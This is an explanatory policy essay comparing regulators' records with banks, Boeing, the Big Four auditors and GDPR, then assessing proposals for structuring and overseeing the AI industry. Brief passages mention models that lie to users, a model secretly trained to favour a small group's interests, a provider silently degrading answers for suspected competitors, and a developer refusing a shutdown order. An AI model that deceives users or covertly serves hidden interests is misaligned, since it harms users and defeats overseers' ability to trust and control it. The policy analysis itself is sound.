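AI safety laws are too new to show how regulators deal with a few powerful companies over many years. Regulators of banks, aircraft makers, auditors and websites have longer records, including some well-documented failures.

### Banking: whether concentrated systems are more stable

Economists disagree about whether having fewer, larger banks makes a crisis less likely. Large banks with few rivals may earn higher profits, which help them absorb losses and give them more to lose from a reckless bet. A few banks may also be easier to supervise than many. But banks that face little competition can charge higher interest, which pushes borrowers into riskier projects. Large banks are also complicated, and they may expect the government to rescue them.

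Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine (2007), in *Bank Concentration and Fragility*, tested these ideas on 69 countries between 1980 and 1997. They counted 47 systemic crises. A crisis was systemic if the government took emergency measures such as freezing deposits, nationalised banks on a large scale or spent at least 2 per cent of national income on rescues, or if bad loans reached 10 per cent of bank assets. They measured concentration as the share of bank assets held by a country's three largest banks. This share averaged 72 per cent and ranged from 19 per cent in the United States to 100 per cent in several African countries.

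Countries with more concentrated banking sectors had fewer crises than countries with similar economic growth, inflation, interest rates and other conditions. A one-standard-deviation increase in concentration (21 percentage points) lowered the chance of a crisis starting in a given year from an average of 4 per cent to about 3 per cent. If those chances stayed the same each year, the probability of at least one crisis in 18 years would fall from 52 to 42 per cent.

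Crises can change concentration, because weak banks close or merge. Beck and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with concentration measured at the start of the period and got a similar result, though from only 20 crises. The study counts crises without measuring how bad they were, so it can't rule out that crises in concentrated systems are rarer but larger. Its data also end a decade before the 2008 crisis.

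The explanation for the result matters more for AI than the result itself. If concentration reduced crises because supervisors could watch a few banks more easily, controlling for the number of banks and the rules on what they could do should have weakened the link, but it didn't. The link disappeared when the researchers controlled for the size of the economy, and weakened when they controlled for the average size of banks. Beck and colleagues suggest that larger banks are safer because they lend to a wider range of borrowers, but they call this evidence exploratory and their measures highly imperfect. Countries whose supervisors had stronger legal powers didn't have fewer crises either, although the data on those powers date from 1999, after the crises had happened.

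### Concentration and competition are different things

Two banks can compete fiercely for the same customers, while a hundred local banks may each have a town to themselves. To separate the two ideas, Cihak, Wolfe and Schaeck (2006), in *Are More Competitive Banking Systems More Stable?*, used a measure called the H-statistic. It adds up how strongly a bank's revenue R responds to the price w of each of its inputs, such as deposits and staff:

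H = Σ (∂ ln R / ∂ ln wᵢ)

Suppose all of a bank's input prices rise by 10 per cent. Under perfect competition, banks that can't cover the higher costs leave the market and the others charge more, so each remaining bank's revenue eventually rises by 10 per cent and H is 1. A monopolist has already set the price that maximises its profit. If it passes on the higher cost, it loses enough customers for its revenue to fall or stay level, so H is zero or negative.

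Across 38 countries between 1980 and 2003, more competitive banking systems had fewer crises and went longer before having one. The published version of this research, *Are competitive banking systems more stable?* (Schaeck, Cihak and Wolfe, 2009), extended the sample to 45 countries and again found that more competitive systems were more stable. It also found that more concentrated systems had more crises, the opposite of what Beck and colleagues had found.

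Later work casts doubt on the competition result and leaves the effect of concentration unsettled. Bandaranayake, Das and Reed (2018), in *A Replication of “Are Competitive Banking Systems More Stable?”*, reproduced the original figures exactly from the original data, but the effect of competition was not significant at the 5 per cent level in any of their further checks. The results for concentration varied with the statistical method and the measure of stability. In *Are Competitive Banking Systems Really More Stable?* (2020), the same researchers kept the countries, years and method the same but used the data suppliers' revised figures, and the competition result lost significance.

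| Study | Countries and years | More concentration | More competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | 69, 1980–1997 | Fewer crises | Fewer crises where rules on entry and activities were looser |
| Schaeck and colleagues | 45, 1980–2005 | More crises | Fewer crises |
| Bandaranayake and colleagues (2018) | The same 45, with further checks | Inconsistent | No significant effect |

The wider literature is just as inconclusive. *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (Havránek and Žigraiová) collected 598 estimates from 31 studies and found that competition has a negligible effect on stability. The estimates depended systematically on how researchers defined competition and stability, and there were signs of moderate publication bias. *Another Look at “Bank Competition and Financial Stability”* (Bandaranayake, Das and Reed, 2019) confirmed the negligible effect and found the same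 in 35 studies that the original analysis had left out.

Bank supervisors have far more experience and better access to records than AI regulators do, so the lack of evidence that concentration makes banks easier to monitor is a reason for caution about the first hypothesis. Having many borrowers can make a bank safer because they rarely all default together. This possible benefit of diversification probably doesn't carry over to AI, because every copy of a model has the same flaws.

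### How "too big to fail" weakens a threat

A bank is "too big to fail" when its collapse would do so much damage that people expect the government to rescue it. This expectation encourages risk-taking, a problem that economists call moral hazard. Suppose a bank can make a bet with equal chances of gaining $100 million and losing $120 million. The bet loses $10 million on average, so a careful owner would refuse it. But if the government covers any loss above $40 million, the owners gain $30 million on average (0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 40) and taxpayers lose $40 million on average (0.5 × 80).

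Size also weakens the threat of punishment. Suppose closing a bank that breaks the law would prevent $2 billion of future harm. If the closure would cost the economy $100 million, the regulator's threat to close the bank is credible. If it would cost $50 billion, the regulator would do more harm by closing the bank than by leaving it open, and the bank knows this. The regulator can still impose a fine, but only one that the bank can survive.

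The American government's treatment of HSBC shows the problem. In December 2012 the British bank admitted breaking American laws on money laundering and sanctions. Drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through its American subsidiary. HSBC paid about $1.92 billion, which one analyst put at five weeks of its income, and agreed to improve its controls. Prosecutors charged none of its employees and, in return for the settlement, suspended the criminal charges against the bank for five years.

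*Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, uses internal Treasury records to report that the Justice Department's money-laundering section recommended prosecuting HSBC. It says senior officials, including Attorney General Eric Holder, overruled the section because they feared serious consequences for the financial system. The Justice Department had asked the Treasury what those consequences might be, but a Treasury official later testified that the Treasury couldn't offer a meaningful assessment. Fear of a crisis therefore seems to have influenced the decision even though nobody had a good estimate of the risk.

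The staff report is partisan and the full committee never adopted it, but Holder had said something similar in public. In March 2013 he told senators that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute. He disavowed the remark two months later, saying people had misconstrued it.

After the 2008 crisis, governments made the largest banks hold more capital to absorb losses and drew up procedures for closing them in an orderly way. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulation, concluded in 2021 that these reforms had reduced moral hazard. It relied on indirect evidence, because authorities had closed few banks this way.

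Bank regulation faced a large test in 2023, when Credit Suisse ran into trouble. The Swiss Federal Council's *Too-big-to-fail regulations* explains that the bank's foreign subsidiaries did not have enough capital behind them, and that averting a financial crisis took both state intervention and a takeover by UBS. The rescue left Switzerland with one giant bank instead of two.

The Swiss government then tried to make UBS safer with finance ministry proposals that would have raised the bank's capital requirements by $22 billion. Swissinfo reported, citing unnamed people, that senior members of parliament had privately assured UBS executives of a compromise. The government softened its plan after a public consultation, and a parliamentary committee later proposed rules that UBS expected to require about $13 billion, according to WealthBriefing (2026). The two amounts aren't directly comparable,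 because UBS could meet the second with a kind of bond instead of shareholders' money. Even so, the episode suggests that a rescue can leave a regulator facing a larger company with more political influence.

A developer that hospitals and ministries relied on could put an AI regulator in the same position. The suspension of Fable 5 came too soon after its launch to test this. The AI regulator's position should be easier in one respect. A bank's failure spreads through its debts to other banks, while customers of a suspended model can often switch to a competitor's if one of similar quality exists. But bank regulators can measure capital and require more of it, and nobody has found an equivalent buffer for an AI model.

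### Aviation: letting the manufacturer check its own design

Boeing and Airbus make nearly all the world's large airliners. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify each new design, but it has never had enough engineers to check every part, so it delegates much of the work to a unit of the manufacturer's own employees. The FAA and the company agree on how to show that the design meets each rule, and the FAA chooses which findings to review itself. For the rest, the company's engineers do the tests and analyses, and the results are approved by colleagues whom the company has authorised to act for the FAA. Before the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, roughly 45 FAA staff oversaw a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people.

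Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a system called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically, reacted to a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing had first designed MCAS to move the tail's horizontal stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees in rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 the company extended the system to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

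The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported in 2019 that FAA staff didn't have complete information about these changes. Information about MCAS was scattered across different documents, and Boeing had not updated all of its safety analyses. The FAA had largely let Boeing approve the relevant safety assessment. In 2016 it also agreed to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

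In September 2020, the Democratic majority of the House transportation committee published an investigation that found problems with delegation itself. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about the test, but the investigators found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded said they had experienced undue pressure. The investigators also described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts.

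Official inquiries disagreed about the remedy. A special committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA should keep delegation but improve it, because the agency could not match the manufacturers' expertise. The FAA had relied on some form of delegation for decades, including with much smaller companies, so the small number of manufacturers can't be the only cause of delegation.

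Boeing had only one serious rival, but it was still under pressure to hurry. Airbus launched a more efficient version of its competing airliner in December 2010, and Boeing responded with the MAX eight months later. Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed any. This gave Boeing a reason to present MCAS as a minor change.

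The FAA eventually used its strongest power, grounding the MAX on 13 March 2019 and keeping it out of service for 20 months, which cost Boeing billions of dollars. But after the first crash, FAA analysts had estimated that without a fix the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime, and the agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. China grounded the MAX two days before the United States did, and the European Union one day before. Independent foreign regulators provided a second safeguard when Boeing's home regulator hesitated.

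The FAA has since found a penalty between a fine and a grounding. After a panel blew off a MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA capped production at 38 aircraft a month and kept that limit until October 2025, when it raised it to 42. A cap limits a manufacturer's growth without taking aircraft away from airlines that already depend on them.

Flying has nevertheless become much safer. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety*, calculated that a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight was one in 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, and one in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes the second MAX crash and most likely the first. The risk fell by a factor of about 39. Over the same decades Lockheed stopped making airliners and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas, so large safety gains are possible in a market with two manufacturers. This doesn't show that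 concentration caused the gains, because better engines, navigation, training and accident investigation also contributed.

Several features of the MAX case also apply to AI. A developer knows its models better than the regulator does, its own staff or an auditor it pays may do much of the checking, and it may change a system after the main safety assessment. Aviation's long-run safety record is harder to reproduce. Aviation regulators require a catastrophic failure of a system to be extremely improbable, usually taken as less than one in a billion flight hours, and they have data from tens of millions of flights a year. Nobody can yet calculate such a rate for a catastrophe caused by AI. The MAX took almost six years from launch to passenger service, while AI developers may release several models a year. A regulator can also ground every aircraft of one type, but it may be unable to withdraw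 an AI model that people have already downloaded.

### Auditing: punishing one of very few firms

Arthur Andersen was one of the "Big Five" accounting firms that audited most of the world's large companies. It had about 85,000 employees when its client Enron, an energy company that had hidden large debts, went bankrupt in December 2001. In March 2002 the Justice Department charged the firm with obstruction of justice for destroying documents about Enron. Clients began leaving before the trial. A jury convicted Andersen in June, and it stopped auditing public companies by the end of August.

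In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Arthur Andersen's conviction because the jury instructions had not properly required proof that the firm knew it was doing wrong. By then the firm had already collapsed. A criminal charge can destroy a business that depends on trust, even if the conviction is later overturned.

The collapse left four large firms, which audited 78 per cent of American public companies. Measured by the companies' sales, their share was 99 per cent, according to the Government Accountability Office (2003) in *Public Accounting Firms*. Each closure makes the next one harder. If N firms of equal size share a market and one closes, each survivor has to take on extra work equal to

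1 / (N − 1)

of what it did before. With twenty firms this is about 5 per cent, with five it is 25 and with four it is 33. Large clients may have even less choice than these figures suggest, because an auditor can't also sell certain consulting services to a company it audits. A bank that already uses one of the four as its auditor and another as its consultant has at most two replacements ready.

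In the government's next major case against one of the remaining firms, KPMG admitted in 2005 that it had helped wealthy clients evade taxes on a large scale. The Justice Department let the firm avoid a conviction in return for paying $456 million and accepting an independent monitor, and prosecuted partners and employees instead. KPMG's conduct was arguably no less serious than Andersen's, but a conviction might have left only three large auditors.

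Regulators still punish the Big Four, mostly with penalties the firms can survive. In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined EY $100 million because employees had cheated on ethics exams and the firm had misled investigators. Repeated scandals suggest that fines have limited power to deter misconduct, though nobody can observe how the firms would have behaved without the fines.

Some foreign regulators have gone further without destroying a firm. After the German payments company Wirecard collapsed, Germany's audit regulator in 2023 barred EY for two years from taking on new audit clients among listed companies and other businesses of public interest, but let it keep existing clients. China suspended PwC's main mainland auditing business for six months in 2024 and fined it over its work for the property developer Evergrande. These cases show that a regulator can punish one of very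 few firms if it has penalties between a fine and closure, and if other firms can take on the business temporarily.

AI testing firms are also few, so a regulator that disqualified one for poor work might have trouble replacing it. The same applies to frontier developers. When Andersen closed, its value largely moved elsewhere with its staff and clients. But a developer that closed would leave behind a model that a creditor could sell or a former employee could copy, so shutting down the company would not by itself make the model safe.

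### Privacy law: whether regulation itself raises concentration

The earlier cases concern how a concentrated industry affects its regulator. Regulation can also affect the industry, because large companies can spread the fixed costs of compliance over more customers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, is a good test of this. It applies to companies of almost any size that handle Europeans' personal data and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover.

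In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) recorded which outside technology vendors more than 27,000 of the most popular websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement, before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect. One week afterwards, websites were using 15 per cent fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors, and concentration among vendors rose by 17 per cent.

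Concentration can rise even if the largest company loses business. Suppose websites have 600 vendor contracts, 240 with one large vendor and 60 with each of six small ones. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is 40² + 6 × 10² = 2,200. Websites then cancel 90 contracts, six with the large vendor and 14 with each small one. The large vendor has fewer contracts, but its share has risen to 45.9 per cent and the index has risen 18 per cent to about 2,590.

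The increase in market concentration the study found came mainly from vendors that use personal data, and from the growing relative shares of companies owned by Google and Facebook. Websites may have trusted well-known vendors to comply, since a site can be liable for what its vendors do with visitors' data. Pop-up requests for consent didn't explain the increase.

By the end of 2018, about seven months after the law took effect, the overall changes in vendor use and concentration had disappeared, but the effect persisted in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely. The overall changes may have faded because websites were very cautious at first and relaxed when large fines didn't follow. If so, stricter enforcement might have raised concentration for longer. The study also measures vendors by how many websites use them, not by their revenue.

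The GDPR may have had a more lasting effect on new products. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They estimate that the law led about a third of the available apps to leave and halved the number of new ones. Many of the apps that left may have had few users or poor privacy practices, so their loss may not have mattered much. But a market can become harder to enter even if the shares of its largest companies don't immediately change.

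The American frontier AI laws differ from the GDPR because their compute and revenue thresholds spare small developers most of the cost. Rules for companies that deploy AI are a closer parallel to the GDPR. A hospital that is legally responsible for its AI supplier's mistakes may choose the best-known developer, even if a smaller one is just as safe. This liability could make deployment more concentrated and expose more customers to the same failure. Under the GDPR, websites could remove a vendor by deleting a few lines of code, and restore it just as easily once the danger of a fine seemed to pass. A hospital that has tested a model and trained its staff to use it would probably switch less often, so an initial move towards large developers might last longer than seven months.

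## Proposals to centralise or decentralise each layer

A government worried about both safety and private power can make a different choice at each layer. For example, it could leave chipmaking to a few companies and still want hundreds of companies selling AI products. In *The concentration of power in AI labs*, Belshaw summarises Alex Chalmers's argument that decentralisation works only within a framework that can coordinate local actors and intervene when things go wrong. Proposals for AI differ mainly over who should have the power to intervene.

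### Compute: private chokepoints, utilities or public clouds

If compute stays concentrated, a handful of chip and cloud companies can count chips, check customers and cut off a developer that breaks a rule. This assumes the government has authority over those companies and keeps its own rules in place, which it often failed to do with chip exports. The largest cloud companies also compete with some of their customers, so a duty to police customers would give them an excuse to delay or refuse service to a rival.

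In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman propose regulating parts of the AI industry much as governments have regulated railways, telephones and electricity, with rules that apply before any harm occurs. They aim to promote competition and fairness, and some of their tools would suit a safety regulator better than others.

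Structural separation bars a company from certain lines of business. The Hepburn Act of 1906 stopped American railways from carrying most goods they had a stake in, so that they would treat all shippers equally. An AI version could stop cloud companies from selling their own models. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists other versions, such as making the largest technology firms sell their cloud businesses or stopping chip designers from investing in AI developers.

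Separating the layers would probably help a safety regulator. If Google's cloud and its AI laboratory were separate companies, the cloud company would hold a contract and a bill for every large training run and would have no stake in the model. The number of large cloud companies would stay the same, so they would be no harder to inspect. But the laboratory would lose its rich parent company, and new investors might press it to release products sooner. Separation can also eliminate real savings, and Narechania and Sitaraman accept that regulators might leave chips and cloud together if that improved the service.

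Nondiscrimination rules let a company keep both businesses but require it to serve all customers on equal terms, usually at published prices. They are harder to enforce than separation, because someone has to compare how the company treats its own division and its rivals. They could also obstruct safety measures. A cloud company that cut off a reckless developer might face a complaint that it was protecting its own model. When OpenAI decided to stop supplying Cursor, a nondiscrimination rule might have required it to prove that its safety concerns were not a pretext for hurting a competitor. Open-access laws have usually allowed exceptions, and a safety exception could work if the law listed the grounds and a regulator made the final decision.

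Interoperability rules make it easier to switch suppliers, for example by requiring different models to accept requests in the same format. Easier switching makes a regulator's threat to suspend a model more credible, because users that depend on it, such as hospitals, could quickly move to another. But a customer banned by one provider for misuse could also switch quickly.

A public option is a government service that competes with private ones. Narechania and Sitaraman support a public cloud for researchers and small companies, but warn that the proposed National AI Research Resource could entrench the largest cloud companies if it only bought their services. A public cloud with 10,000 H100 chips would have about 0.6 per cent of the compute that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. It would hardly affect prices, but regulators could use it to test models without borrowing computers from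 the companies under test. A cloud owned jointly by universities, non-profits and the government could serve the same purpose, with less risk that one ministry would control all the research.

Subsidies can reduce concentration and increase a government's authority at the same time. The CHIPS Act of 2022 committed $52.7 billion to American semiconductor programmes. A new chip factory in the United States gives American inspectors another site to visit and may also add a supplier. But the Commerce Department wanted at least two large manufacturing clusters without committing to have two independent firms run them. Subsidies to the leading manufacturers may extend their lead.

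### Data: many sources and common screens

Narechania and Sitaraman also recommend public datasets, which would let small developers train models without depending on the technology giants. They suggest that if a harm comes from training data, regulating the companies that store and process the data may work better than regulating models. A safety agency could remove hazardous material from a dataset before publishing it, and require developers to screen their private data in the same way.

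The danger is that everyone would share the screen's blind spots, much as many image generators shared the errors in LAION-5B. For hazardous knowledge, however, separate screens can be worse. Suppose ten developers each use their own screen, and each screen misses a different, random 5 per cent of hazardous documents. A malicious user who can reach all ten models could find one that had trained on any given document with a probability of

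1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If all ten developers used the same screen, only 5 per cent of the documents would get through to any of them. Independent errors protect a customer who compares several answers, but they help an attacker who needs only one model with the right knowledge.

A government could therefore encourage many sources of data but require all of them to pass the same two screens, built separately so that each catches some of what the other misses. Developers outside its jurisdiction could still ignore the requirement.

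Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest federated learning, in which several companies would train one shared model while each kept its own data and contributed only what the model had learned from it. This would spread the benefits of private data, but it would make screening harder to check because nobody could inspect the whole dataset. Each participant would have to screen its own data and let an auditor verify the results.

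### Models: one Western project or several

Some people want the US government to merge the leading developers into one project, or close all but one. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine the idea in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

A single project would have no Western competitor to race. Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit may be smaller than it looks, because regulation could also restrain several companies, and companies sometimes compete to be safer or expose each other's failures. The effect on racing with China is unclear. Pooling American chips might lengthen the American lead and leave more time to pause before the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by pooling its own resources, and a government that had justified the project as a race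 against China would find it politically hard to stop.

The effect on security is also uncertain. One project has fewer systems to defend and could get the government's best protection, but it would attract more determined spies. A reader of the forum version, *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, imagined a spy with a 50 per cent chance of stealing the model from a single project. Spreading the same effort over three projects might lower the chance at each to 33 per cent, but the chance of at least one theft would be

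1 − 0.67³ ≈ 0.70

Another reader argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest one. One author replied that the projects need only be secure enough, and expected that the US government could strongly protect two to five of them.

Hadshar and Davidson base their conclusion mostly on how a single project would concentrate power. It would have no Western rival with the expertise and incentive to expose its misconduct, and little commercial reason to sell its best systems to anyone else. It would also be close to the government. A small group could train the project's models to secretly favour the group's interests, and outsiders would be less likely to find out. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the more extreme possibility that the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government.

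Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralisation is "probably net bad", but they are very unsure. They say they might be wrong if governments can't regulate several companies racing each other, or if losing control of AI is a much greater danger than they think. They put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent, so someone who started from Gan's figure of 75 per cent could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion.

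In the forum discussion, the main argument for a single project was that each additional project adds another chance of catastrophe. If each of five projects has an independent 5 per cent chance of building an AI that causes a catastrophe, the total risk is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. One author replied that five projects also make five attempts at solving the safety problem, and one success could help everyone. It would do so only if the successful project shared its method or its AI could protect people from the others. The critic doubted that companies would give valuable safety methods to competitors.

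The critic later added that customers had kept using capable models that lied to them, which weakens the case that competition rewards safety. The author agreed, but still thought two projects were probably better than one or six. This advice is more useful to a government than a choice between monopoly and an open market, although neither side had data that could show how many projects would be best.

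Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a central body could regulate several projects by requiring its approval for any attempt to train much more capable AI. Their critic considered this a form of centralisation, but the body would not own the models, so it could stop a project without gaining the project's capabilities. In Gan's model, enforcing one pace on several labs removes the incentive to race as completely as a monopoly would. The American government stopped one company's model, Claude Fable 5, within days, but it has never enforced a common pace.

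### One restricted project, or a research commons

A mixed design would centralise only the training of the base model. One public or closely supervised project would pre-train the model and test it for catastrophic risks. More than five private companies would then fine-tune it, build products and sell access. The law would bar the project from selling products or lobbying, so it could not use its position to charge monopoly prices or buy political influence. Only one organisation could make the base model more powerful, so there would be no Western race to do so.

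Hadshar and Davidson had not seen a plan that seemed nearly strong enough to restrain a centralised AI project once it had great power. Its staff could use the AI agents it needed for research for other purposes. Every product built on the project's model would inherit that model's faults. If the project kept the parameters on its own servers, it could switch off a dangerous version everywhere, but it could also cut off any company it disliked. If it gave copies to companies, each copy would be another target for thieves. A trial with a less capable model would reveal some of these problems at lower risk.

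In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, computer scientist Andy Konwinski (2026) calls for spreading power more widely through a research commons, where people from universities, companies and public bodies could do frontier research without joining a private laboratory. The commons would need frontier-scale compute, access to the best models, and public and philanthropic money. Konwinski argues that safety depends on many researchers being free to find mistakes.

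pgasawa points out in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* that developers still decide which outside evaluators can test their models, when, and how much of the results to publish. A commons with its own models could let evaluators study dangerous behaviour without developers' permission.

Konwinski admits that even a well-funded commons will not match the largest laboratories' budgets, but he hopes that scarcity will lead it to methods they have overlooked. He told Sources that an open ecosystem could control the benchmarks that shape developers' goals. That seems more achievable than matching the largest laboratories' training runs. But a commons that succeeded at the frontier would face the same decision as Anthropic and OpenAI about who may use a dangerous model. It could publish its safety findings and withhold the parameters, but it would then be less open than its supporters want. Its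 openness would not end the race either, since in Gan's model only full and immediate publication by every lab does that.

Open models don't remove the need for action on compute. Narechania and Sitaraman note that open-source developers still depend on a few cloud companies, which can copy their work or favour their own products. In 2019 Amazon released a database service based on MongoDB, an open-source product, competing with its developers. A research commons that rented servers from these companies would face the same risks.

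### Deployment: sector regulators and gatekeepers

A government could encourage many companies to sell AI products and let existing agencies regulate them. A health agency would judge diagnostic tools, and a transport agency would judge self-driving cars. This approach suits harms that appear within one industry. Competition can also push companies to make their products more accurate. Narechania and Sitaraman describe cancer-diagnosis software that has no rival because of its owner's private data, so the owner has little reason to spend money on improving its accuracy.

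Some misuse, however, such as asking a model for help making a virus, isn't confined to one industry, and a malicious user can try one provider after another until one helps. For such misuse, Narechania and Sitaraman suggest controls at a point that every user has to pass through. A law could make cloud or model companies liable for their customers' actions, which would push them to screen users, or it could require users to have training and a licence. Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge that these rules might also keep new companies out of the market.

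Gatekeepers may screen for their own benefit. In June 2026 Anthropic faced criticism for a policy that could silently worsen answers for users who seemed to be training competing AI. Anthropic reversed the policy, but Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its to make. A law could limit compulsory screening to a short public list of catastrophic uses and leave everything else to sector regulators. It could also make providers tell users when they block a request, and let users appeal. Attackers would learn something from the refusals, but honest users could challenge mistakes.

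### Oversight: one regulator or several private ones

In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark of Anthropic propose that governments delegate much of the work of regulation. The paper develops an idea from their *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). A government would set the outcome it wants and license several private regulators that can show they achieve it. AI companies would have to hire one of them but could choose which. The regulators would compete on cost and convenience, and would lose their licences if they missed the government's target.

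One of Hadfield and Clark's examples is the risk that terrorists could use a model to make biological weapons. The government would license companies to do red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model do something dangerous. A group of experts would decide whether a licensed company's tests justified high confidence that the model did not give terrorists extra help. Developers would have to hire a licensed tester by a fixed date. Hadfield and Clark expect the guaranteed demand to attract investors, as well as engineers whom a government agency could not hire.

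A single public regulator has no competitor to undercut its standards, but it may be slow, short of experts or captured by industry. With private regulators, a developer can choose the most lenient. Suppose a private regulator could win an extra contract worth $20 million by overlooking a problem, but would lose a licence worth $200 million if the government found out. Its expected loss is $10 million if the chance of discovery is 5 per cent, which is less than the contract is worth, but $30 million if the chance is 15 per cent, which is more. Once one regulator relaxes its tests, honest ones lose customers unless they do the same.

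The government therefore has to check the assessors' results itself. It could judge tests of self-driving cars by counting accidents, but it can't wait for terrorist attacks to learn which biological tests are too easy. Its own experts would need to retest some models after the assessors had approved them. *Both eyes open* (2023), a game-theory study of regulatory markets, recommends paying private regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. If regulators were paid only for catching violations, developers could adjust to the level of inspection, and the regulators would then have little reason to improve.

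Market concentration would also make private regulators dependent on individual clients. If five frontier developers were divided equally among five regulators, a regulator that lost its client would lose all its income from frontier developers. If 1,000 companies were divided equally among ten regulators, losing one client would reduce a regulator's income by about 1 per cent. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three developers could not support a competitive market, and suggest that regulators licensed in several countries would have more customers. This doesn't help much if the customers are the same five developers everywhere. Private regulators therefore seem better suited to the many companies that deploy AI than to the few that build frontier models.

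American legislators are nevertheless considering this approach for frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest ones hire licensed "independent verification organisations", according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five such organisations, whose certificates would give companies some legal protection in court, but not immunity. The non-profit Fathom describes a model in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that companies would opt into. The most reckless developer could then stay out, so only a compulsory scheme would cover every developer that matters.

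Supporters compare the scheme with established safety checks. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) says Boeing would not decide alone whether an aircraft with a structural problem was ready to fly. But Hadfield and Clark treat the 737 MAX and the failure of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as warnings. In both cases, the government did too little to oversee those it relied on.

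AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that underestimated a risk would lose its own money. That should work for ordinary accidents with a record of past claims, but less well for a catastrophe that could bankrupt the insurer, because the insurer could not lose more than it had. A simpler remedy is for a public regulator to choose each developer's assessor and set the fee. Assessors would no longer compete for customers, but there are so few frontier developers that little useful competition would be lost.

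### A dangerous capability found after release

Suppose a government combined several of these proposals. A few cloud companies operate separately from the developers, five developers follow a common rule on training, and a public regulator assigns their assessors. One developer releases a hosted model, and 200 companies build it into their products. Three weeks later, a university team using a public research cloud finds that the model can break into the control systems of water-treatment plants, which the assessor's tests had missed.

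| Actor | What it could detect | What it could stop | What fails if it refuses to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| University team | The capability, through its own tests | Nothing | The regulator may not learn of the danger until an attack |
| Developer | Suspicious requests in the records it can see | Every copy on its servers | The regulator has to go to the cloud company |
| Assessor | Similar weaknesses in other models it has tested | Its own certification | Other developers may not get a warning |
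| The 200 companies | Misuse by their own customers | Their own products | Their products stay available until the developer cuts them off |
| Cloud company | Unusual use of compute, but usually not its purpose | The servers it rents to the developer | The regulator needs a court order if the developer refuses too |
| Public regulator | Patterns across reports from everyone else | The model, if the law lets it order a shutdown | Safety depends on the companies' voluntary action |

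The developer would probably respond fastest. It could block the relevant requests within hours, search its records for earlier misuse and withdraw the model if the filter failed. Interoperability rules would help customers switch to another model. The European Commission can already restrict a model's access to the EU market. Unless Congress gave it a new power, an American regulator would have to rely on existing law, as the Commerce Department did with export controls.

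Structural separation, which would prevent a developer and a cloud company from having the same owner, gives the regulator a second chance to shut down a model that researchers consider dangerous. The developer might refuse the regulator's order because it thought the researchers had exaggerated the danger, but the regulator could then order the cloud company to disconnect the model. If the two companies had the same owner, the same executives could refuse both orders. Separation would do nothing about a developer with its own data centres unless the law also made such developers sell them.

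The outcome would be much worse if the developer had published the parameters and the 200 companies ran their own copies. Even if each company had a 99 per cent chance of removing the model within a day, the chance that all of them would do so would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. No one could recall a copy that an attacker had already saved.

The regulator would therefore need to warn the water companies at once and help them repair their systems. It should do so even if the developer had switched off a hosted model, because another model might have the same capability.
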